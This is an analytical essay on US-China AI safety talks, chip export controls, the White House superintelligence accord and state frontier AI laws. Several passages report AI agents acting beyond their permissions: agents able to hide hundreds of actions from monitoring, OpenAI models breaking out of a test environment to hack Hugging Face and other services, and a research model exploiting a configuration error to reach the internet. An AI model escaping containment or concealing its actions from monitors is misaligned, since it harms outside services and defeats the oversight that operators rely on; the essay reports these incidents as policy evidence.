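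An eight-month lead is useful commercially, but it is a weak basis for writing rules that other countries are supposed to follow for years, and it may not last. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to gain much of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that Chinese products were fast narrowing the gap, and that Beijing calls the accusations groundless. If the accusations are true, the export strategy partly undermines itself, because wider sales spread American safeguards but also give competitors more chances to collect answers and train on them.

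Supporters can reply that eight months is enough for the most important task, preparing for the danger. Suppose an American model first gives real help with a pathogen in January. A comparable Chinese model would then be available to download in about September, and officials could act in the meantime, as they did with Mythos, when the Treasury got the banks to start patching. But a bank can patch software in weeks, whereas better defences against a new pathogen could take years. The Action Plan does contain one faster measure for biology, which would require research institutions with federal funding to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Washington would still need other countries to adopt the same screening, and the plan proposes to work on that with allies.

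Bessent's remark that China is talking because the United States is ahead raises a problem for his side. If he is right, American bargaining power is greatest while the lead lasts, and since the lead may shrink, the United States has a reason to bargain now. Waiting makes sense only if the lead will hold or grow, which is partly why people who want the United States to set the standards often want tighter export controls too. Bessent seems unsure that the lead is safe. The Business Times quoted his recent warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

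### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is the closest thing the United States has to a national safety standard that all these companies accept.

The companies promise four layers of checks. They will monitor their models, during both training and use, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it too, and an independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026),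 which quotes the text at length, the companies will also meet to establish common "standards and best practices".

CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord has no legal force. The report, by the Associated Press, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing and pointed to hacking incidents that had recently come to light. Those incidents also matter to the case for letting the leading developer set the standards, because its system is often the first to cause trouble, so it learns of the new risk first.

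Any country that wants to adopt the American standard also faces a practical difficulty. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one tested its model against expert virologists and the other used a multiple-choice quiz. An official in Seoul could copy the four layers into Korean law but would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous result. The companies' meetings may settle that, but until they do, Bessent's "US best practices" are the practices of several companies and may differ a good deal.

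Supporters reply that standards often begin this way. Companies try out methods, the ones that work become common, and a legislature later makes them compulsory. The accord acknowledges that it may make sense over time to turn its steps into law. This approach is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, and a bad early law could do harm. But the United States is asking foreign governments to follow a rule it has not yet imposed on its own companies, which weakens its case abroad. A federal testing law would strengthen that case more than another export programme.

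### Models outside the standard

The most serious objection concerns open-weight models from China. If the university in Jakarta downloads DeepSeek's model and runs it on its own computers, it has no contract with an American developer, and no American company can see what it does or cut it off. It can also retrain the model to remove DeepSeek's refusals. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek trailed American developers in performance, security and adoption, but was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Many users evidently accept a model that is good enough if it is cheaper or less restricted than the best one.

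Defenders of the American approach answer that the United States can compete for those users. StratNews Global's *U.S. Promotes AI and Maritime Tech at APEC to Counter China* reports that Washington has started a $20 million fund to help APEC economies adopt American AI. That is a small sum compared with the cost of one large data centre. The Action Plan also encourages American companies to release their own open-weight models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Such a group could agree on common tests for the models its members buy.

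It would help if the partners felt they had a say in the rules. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found that the Action Plan mostly treats them as potential customers or obstacles to bring into line, and seeks to make them dependent on American products. Countries that dislike this can turn to other suppliers.

Whether winning customers is enough depends on the danger. If the worry is that ordinary businesses will use badly tested AI in hospitals or power grids, an American standard that covered 90 percent of users would prevent most of the harm. But a terrorist looking for help with a pathogen needs only one model, and he will choose the most useful one that does not refuse. Reducing that danger depends little on the American share of the market and mostly on whether the makers of the remaining models, many of them Chinese, test and restrict what they release.

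Bessent keeps returning to the danger from terrorists and criminals, but his plans have changed since May. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected an exchange of testing practices by November. That exchange is still compatible with what McBride and Thierer recommend, but it gives Chinese officials more say than the plan to "roll those out to the world" did, because they can propose practices of their own.

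## The case that an agreement would restrain American firms and not Chinese ones

Some critics want the talks to produce only non-binding steps, such as an exchange of testing practices, because they expect that American companies would keep binding obligations and Chinese companies would not. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this case most directly in *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the Beijing summit of May 2026 with the advice "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". The institute approved of a crisis hotline, voluntary norms and even a search for consensus on military AI, but opposed enforceable limits on AI development.

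The argument is that talks between great powers gradually turn into commitments, and that because violations of an AI commitment are hard to detect, the country that complies falls behind the one that cheats.

### Whether talks drift into commitments

The institute's evidence for drift includes two treaties that began as talks: the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan later left openly, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke in secret. The institute also feared that negotiators from Bessent's Treasury, who know tariffs and currencies, would agree to AI commitments and metrics because these look like results at the end of a summit.

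The talks have produced little of that kind so far. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions both fit what the institute had approved in advance. Bessent presented the military understanding as a major achievement of Trump's Asia trip, as the institute might have predicted. But The Straits Times reported that he also said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Two months later he announced "joint guardrails", but neither government has published a text that would make them binding.

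A voluntary norm could also become binding on American firms without either government signing anything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework from 2028 and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If Washington and Beijing agreed on a voluntary norm for bioweapons tests and OpenAI wrote it into its framework, the Illinois attorney general could seek a penalty if OpenAI then ignored it. A Chinese company that had never written the norm into an Illinois framework would not face that penalty. The norm would therefore restrain only the American company, even though the institute recommends voluntary norms because they require nobody to hold back.

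### Who would notice a violation

The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent to battleship tonnage, which the naval powers could measure, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. It also argues that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that violates it. This is a serious problem for limits on training, but less of one for rules about released models, which outsiders can examine.

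The two countries also differ in how easily a violation would become public. Suppose both have made the bioweapons promise, and an American company releases a model without running the test. A safety engineer at the company would know. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will forbid the company to retaliate against her if she reports a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. She could also go to a newspaper, which would not need the government's permission to publish. If the case reached court, a judge could order the company to hand over its emails. Chinese officials could learn much of this by reading the American press.

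An engineer who knew the same thing about a Chinese company would have fewer ways to report it. The Communist Party controls the courts and censors the press, and the authorities could treat her information as a state secret. The Chinese government might still punish the company, but it would decide whether foreigners found out. Washington would have to rely on intelligence, a leak or Beijing's word.

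American companies have already disclosed much under this kind of scrutiny. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Almost a third of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in November dealt with risks from its models, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

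Beijing would point out that this openness has limits. The Illinois act exempts companies' incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. If a company trained a model for an American intelligence agency, the public might never hear of it.

CAISI already tests open-weight Chinese models, so some Chinese conduct is easy to observe. These tests can't prove whether a company ran its own bioweapons test, but if a model readily gives dangerous help, the company probably skipped the test or ignored the result. The difference in visibility between American and Chinese firms is therefore greatest for training runs and unreleased models, and much smaller for models anyone can download.

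### Speech, code and theft

McBride and Thierer worry that an agreement would require the United States to give up secrets and freedoms. (Thierer works at the R Street Institute, so the two arguments are not independent.) Nuclear weapons need scarce or bulky components, which inspectors can track. McBride and Thierer argue that to monitor AI, states would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which companies are unlikely to grant. They point out that developers refused early access even to the first government safety institutes.

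American developers have since become more willing to show models to their own government. By June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, Semafor noted, citing The New York Times.

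Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor after the Beijing summit that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement", so the disagreement is not simply partisan.

Blumenthal's fear is reasonable, but how much could be stolen depends on what the two sides exchange. The notices in the bioweapons promise would not have to include code or model weights. A detailed exchange of test questions would be riskier, because the questions could reveal what American scientists consider dangerous. If Chinese inspectors had to examine the model itself, Blumenthal would have a strong case. American law already guards against some of this. CSIS reports that in June 2026 Washington issued an export control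 directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

The free-speech objection also concerns a loss that only the American side would bear, since Chinese negotiators have no First Amendment to give up. But McBride and Thierer overstate the danger that a treaty would take away American rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution. An American company could therefore challenge a rule about what its model may output, and might win. The United States, rather than China, could then be the country that failed to carry out the agreement's speech provisions.

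McBride and Thierer conclude that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". As evidence that such countries will not take part, they cite China's refusal to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. That refusal fits poorly with the idea that China signs whatever it likes and then cheats, since a government that saw no downside to signing would have had little reason to refuse. China had also accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons two months before their article appeared.

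### How much cheating an agreement can survive

A small model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let R be the value to the United States if both countries restrain themselves, P the value of an open race, and S the value if the United States complies while China cheats. Let q be the chance that China cheats and the United States does not notice at first. On average, signing is then worth

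(1 − q)R + qS.

Signing beats an open race if this is greater than P, which rearranges to

q < (R − P) / (R − S).

If R is 3, P is 1 and S is −3, the limit is 2/6, so signing is worthwhile only if the chance of undetected cheating is below one third. Now suppose the United States discovers the cheating after a few months and leaves the agreement before China gains much advantage. If that raises S to 0, the limit rises to 2/3, and the agreement is worth signing even if China is somewhat more likely to cheat than to comply.

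| Case | R | P | S | Signing pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | −3 | 33% |
| Early detection and exit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Restraint is barely better than a race | 1.5 | 1 | −3 | 11% |
| Losing the lead would be a disaster | 3 | 1 | −9 | 17% |
| Narrow promise to test for bioweapons help | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 80% |

All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the units mean nothing except in comparison with one another.

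The result depends most on the assumption that mutual restraint is better than a race. If R is no greater than P, the United States shouldn't sign even with perfect verification. Critics of a treaty probably see little difference between the two, because they expect the United States to win a race and think the dangers are exaggerated. McBride and Thierer, writing in January 2025, cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The hacking incidents of 2026 make it harder to believe that an open race is harmless, though they don't settle whether AI will create new biological threats.

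The size of the loss matters nearly as much. The last row has a high limit because a company that tests whether its model could help someone make bioweapons, while its rival does not, loses some time and money but can still build a better model. A cap on training would be closer to the first or fourth row.

The formula also assumes that China won't cheat if it expects the United States to notice at once. If there is instead a one-in-four chance that China cheats anyway, gets caught immediately and sends both countries back to an open race, the limit in the starting case falls from a third to a quarter. The value of q depends on how easy the promised conduct is to observe and how much China would gain by breaking the promise. Negotiators can influence both when they choose the subject of the agreement.

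### What already restrains American companies

The model also compares an agreement with an open race, but the race is not fully open for American companies. The R Street Institute warns against the United States volunteering "to limit or control its AI firms", though three states have already imposed duties on those firms.

California, New York and Illinois all cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place most of the duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious incidents. The main differences, as Latham & Watkins set them out, are these:

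| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

In all three states, a company has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic must register in New York by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

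None of the three laws limits how capable a model may become. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds, and a $3 million penalty is less than one percent of revenue even for the smallest "large" developer. CSIS found that the laws mostly follow what the industry was already doing. An earlier California bill would have required companies to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The R Street Institute is therefore right that little law prevents American companies from building more capable models. Thierer nevertheless regards state regulation as a handicap. He told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that allowing a patchwork of state rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot".

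The state laws also apply to foreign companies. New York's covers any qualifying model developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company is based, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A Chinese developer that sold a frontier model to New Yorkers would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. But it could avoid them by training with less compute, and the attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no American office. State law therefore already creates, on a small scale, the imbalance that critics fear from a treaty.

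Federal law may also override state AI laws. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge the state laws in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to replace them with a light national framework. If the administration succeeds, the open race in the model will become more realistic.

Companies have restrained themselves more than the law has restrained them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.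 OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it watched.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

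OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about a tenth of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured over DeepSeek. Some work stayed on hold for longer, so the real delay may have been greater. OpenAI accepted the delay even though no Chinese competitor had promised to pause too, which suggests that a company can make short, targeted pauses without losing its lead.

A critic of treaties can fairly answer that OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume. Under an agreement, it might have to wait for diplomats, or for the twelve months' notice that can apply when a treaty has no withdrawal terms. The pauses are good evidence that American companies can tolerate some restraint, but much weaker evidence that they can tolerate restraint they cannot end by themselves.

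### Ways to limit the loss

Negotiators could set a notice period much shorter than twelve months and let either side suspend its duties as soon as the other misses a required report. This would bring S closer to 0, but only if the United States noticed the breach and could recover quickly. OpenAI restarted its training within days because it still had its staff, chips and data centres. If an agreement had stopped the United States from building data centres for three years, it would still lack them after leaving. An exit clause therefore protects a country much better when the agreement covers testing than when it limits construction.

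The two governments could also move in small, reciprocal steps. Each might begin by telling the other whether its companies had tested the open-weight models already in circulation. If China did so, the United States would agree to notices for new models, and a duty to test could follow later. If China stopped cooperating at any stage, the United States would have lost only what it gave up at that stage. But China could keep its promises until one required a real sacrifice, so its compliance on notices would be weak evidence that it would obey a limit on training.

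Limiting an agreement to a narrow subject reduces the risk more directly. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so China has its own reason to keep the bioweapons promise, and American companies would give up little by keeping it even if China did not. A general promise to slow down would be riskier because it would require both countries to give up the advantage they are competing for.

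The critics also leave out what a Chinese accident could do to American companies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors within months, and Siemens, a German company that had helped to build them, left the nuclear business. A disaster with a Chinese model could similarly lead American legislators to impose much harsher rules on OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not their models were safe. American companies have a commercial interest in preventing such a disaster, but an agreement would help only if it led Chinese companies to take precautions, such as testing their models, that they would otherwise skip.

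## Whether AI safety should be bargained against chips and trade

Washington could try to get such precautions from Beijing by offering something in exchange, most obviously advanced chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), thought export controls upset China more than almost anything except Taiwan.

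Analysts disagree about how to use that. Some would tighten the controls until Beijing has a reason to accept limits on AI, while others would keep chips out of the safety talks altogether. One could also argue for linking the two, on the grounds that China will not restrain its AI companies while the United States cuts them off from chips.

### How linkage works

Governments link two issues when one side would block a deal on the first and the other would block a deal on the second. Suppose the United States wants China to test whether its open-weight models can help people make bioweapons, and to withhold those that can. China expects this to slow its companies. It also wants better chips, which the United States would rather not sell.

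| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| China tests models and withholds those that fail | +2 | −1 |
| The United States licenses better chips | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +1 | +2 |

The numbers are invented. China would refuse a deal on testing alone and the United States would refuse a deal on chips alone, but both would gain from the package. If giving China better chips harmed the United States by 3 instead of 1, the package would be worth −1 to the United States, which would refuse it. Much of the disagreement about trading chips for safety is about the size of that harm. Better chips would also let Chinese companies train more capable models, which would make a broken testing promise more dangerous.

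If China then skipped the tests, Washington could stop issuing chip licences, but it couldn't take back chips already delivered. Computing power that Chinese companies rent in American data centres would be better to trade, because the United States could switch it off.

A government can also link subjects through threats, by taking something away until the other side gives in. That works only if the other side believes that giving in will end the punishment.

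### Trade for emigration

Henry Kissinger made linkage a regular method of American policy towards the Soviet Union, but Congress provided its clearest test. In August 1972 Moscow imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, most of them Jews. In October the two governments signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same low tariffs as most countries' goods. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny those tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

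At first the pressure seemed to work. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Jackson then publicly asked for more, announcing in October 1974 that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied having promised this. Congress meanwhile capped new credits at $300 million over four years, reducing the reward just as the conditions became harder. The Jackson-Vanik amendment became law in January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviet government refused to bring the trade agreement into force. About 13,000 Jews left in 1975.

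Emigration rose again to about 51,000 in 1979, although the law had not changed, and collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The general state of relations probably mattered more than the tariffs did. The episode is weak evidence against linkage in general, but it suggests that a proud government will refuse a small reward if accepting it means giving in publicly. Emigration was also easier to verify than secret training runs are, because outsiders could count the emigrants.

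### McGuire's case for pressure

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire argued for putting pressure on China in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. He agrees that both countries want to keep AI-designed bioweapons away from non-state actors, but he believes Beijing worries more about falling behind and sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He thinks an effective agreement is impossible as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

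McGuire describes three ways to change this:

1. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises and does not use its new capabilities against the United States.
2. It could tighten the controls as far as possible and widen the American lead.
3. It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change minds in Beijing.

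He recommends "maximum pressure" alongside a dialogue that covers safety but excludes export controls. He thinks loosening the controls would gamble on Chinese goodwill, while waiting would gamble on a disaster.

McGuire's main evidence that pressure could work is China's dependence on American technology. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much new AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Chinese companies use more than China produces because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, the last through the cloud. They also use American tools to make their own chips. McGuire thinks the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24 if Washington cut off all this access.

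Faced with a gap that wide, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and would want limits on it, even modest ones. McGuire expects China would then also keep its side of the agreement, because the United States could use its superior models to detect and punish cheating. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he does not explain how a better model would find a hidden training run, and he believes any agreement signed now would be impossible to verify.

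His plan also gives China little to gain from good behaviour. He compares chips to nuclear weapons technology, which the United States and the Soviet Union never shared. This suggests he would not sell China more chips even after it signed, leaving American restraint as its only reward.

### Separate talks on safety

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would also leave export controls out of the talks. They reject giving China more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open-source models, and they think it would be a mistake to use safety talks to hold those models back. They point out that nearly all Chinese models are open source and that Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to weaken its companies. Washington also encourages American companies to release open models,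 so the demand would look odd.

McGuire hopes talks will eventually lead to limits on Chinese AI development, with export controls supplying the pressure. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to help with shared technical risks, whatever happens to the controls. They note that people who want tighter controls, including McGuire, can still support cooperation on safety.

AI safety is difficult to keep separate from chips because Beijing can raise chips whenever it likes, as it did in Geneva in 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

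Separate talks can still work when the promise requires little sacrifice. China accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons without getting any chips in return. The following month, the United States widened its chip controls and China banned exports of several minerals to the United States, but neither government is known to have withdrawn the sentence. A promise to test whether models can help make bioweapons might require little enough to survive a similar dispute.

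China would give up far more by accepting a limit on development, and this is where the argument for linkage is strongest. Because China makes so few AI chips, it would be agreeing to stay behind under a rule its rival proposed. Access to more computing power for hospitals, factories and business software could make the limit easier to accept. But the same chips would also be useful for training frontier models, so the United States would have to trust China not to use them for that.

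### Licences for the H200

Chip sales in 2026 give some idea of how much Washington could get in such a trade. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and equivalent chips. It now reviews each application individually under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

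Under the licences, exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, buyers had to screen their own customers, and a US laboratory had to test the chips, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington also put a 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

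None of these conditions concerns the safety of the buyer's AI models. BIS could add one, for example by requiring each Chinese buyer to test whether its models can help people make bioweapons and to publish the results. This would apply directly to the companies without a treaty. But it would be useful only if Chinese companies wanted the chips and Beijing allowed their import.

*Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (WFTV, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Many of the approvals did not lead to deliveries, partly because China has its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according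 to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China, for reasons it has not made public.

Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. His explanation fits Beijing's import limits. If he is right, the H200 is worth much less as a bargaining offer than China's complaints about export controls suggest. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be worth more, but Washington forbids their export to China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed on social media that DeepSeek and three other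 Chinese companies had used Blackwell chips for their latest models anyway.

### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS moved towards the policy McGuire had recommended. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it will rent a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

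Shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also repealed a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. BIS had already declined to enforce that system.

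The rule leaves several routes open. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Chinese companies can also keep renting from data centres inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS had closed another possible gap on 31 May by telling exporters they needed licences to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies. That requirement dated from 2023.

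The Commerce Department appears to have had domestic reasons for acting in November. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The department said only that the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions. No American official has publicly told Beijing what it could do about AI safety to have the rule relaxed, so the rule cannot work as a threat to secure safety commitments. McGuire wouldn't mind, since he wants the pressure to continue.

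China's Foreign Ministry said the US chip rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides", and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* and The Business Times. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested the dispute might affect the AI dialogue expected that month. If the dialogue did not happen, nobody has shown that the rule was the reason.

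### The same officials and the same truce

Chips, trade and AI safety are already hard to separate because the same people handle them. Bessent said in June that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and the point person on the economic relationship with China (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* called him the lead American official for relations with China. When Bessent met He Lifeng in New York in September, they discussed both trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

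BIS said that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had both directed and written the chip rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese officials who discuss AI incidents with the Treasury are therefore dealing with a department that helped to cut off their companies' computing power, and they are unlikely to treat the two subjects as unrelated.

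Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that lowered tariffs and suspended several Chinese limits on mineral exports. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times described an unwritten bargain within the truce, under which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. Chips are therefore already linked to minerals, and if Washington tightens chip controls to get a safety agreement, China can respond by cutting off gallium, which would hurt American manufacturers.

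The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. Bessent announced a two-month extension in September after meeting He, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). On 9 November, China suspended its own measures for the same period, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Despite its threats over the chip rule, China extended the pause on its minerals ban on 24 November, until 27 January 2027. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

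### What a package deal could cost

Suppose Bessent and He negotiated one large deal in January. The truce would continue for a year, China would buy more American crops, Washington would relax the data centre rule, and China would promise to test whether its AI models could help someone make bioweapons. Suppose also that on the last night He offered to buy another five million tonnes of soybeans if the tests became voluntary.

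Bessent would have good political reasons to accept. Trump could announce the soybean purchases the next morning, and the public might not notice the missing tests for years. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a deal could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's midterm losses. Purchases are also easy to count. In September Bessent could say that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans and falling short on other farm goods, but he would find it much harder to say whether China was testing its models properly.

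A package could also make safety depend on the truce. If the incident channel were one of the truce's terms, it could lapse on 10 January along with the tariff relief. The two governments would then be without it during a trade war, when each would be most inclined to blame the other if an AI agent broke into a power grid. Negotiators could avoid this by putting the channel in a separate text with no expiry date and using trade concessions only to get it signed. A breach would no longer trigger trade penalties automatically, but for a hotline the trade-off seems worthwhile.

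Bargaining over chip controls could also make it harder to persuade other countries to enforce them. American officials cite national security when they ask Malaysia and Singapore to help enforce the controls. If the United States relaxed them in return for soybean purchases, both countries could reasonably wonder why they should turn away Chinese customers.

### Whether pressure would make China sign

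A lead measured in time grows slowly. Even if Chinese AI stopped improving, an American lead of eight months would take ten months to reach 18. If Chinese AI improved at half the American pace, the same growth would take 20 months. McGuire writes that models double in capability every four months, and at that rate they would be about 32 times as capable after 20 months. Many of the dangers a safety agreement is meant to prevent could arrive before China felt enough pressure to sign one. McGuire could reply that China would not sign a serious agreement during those months anyway.

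The November rule seems capable of hurting China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas computing to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Together they make up almost 40 percent, though the rule's exceptions and patchy enforcement would leave China with some of it. The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent at their lowest.

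Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent the same day. Investors evidently expected Chinese companies to buy more chips at home. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority was to "wean the country off the US within the next two to three years", and that the timeline had accelerated. James reported that Chinese-made chips already dominated the country's market, but a high share of a market short of foreign chips is weak evidence of high total output. If McGuire's 2 percent is roughly right, Wong's two or three years look optimistic.

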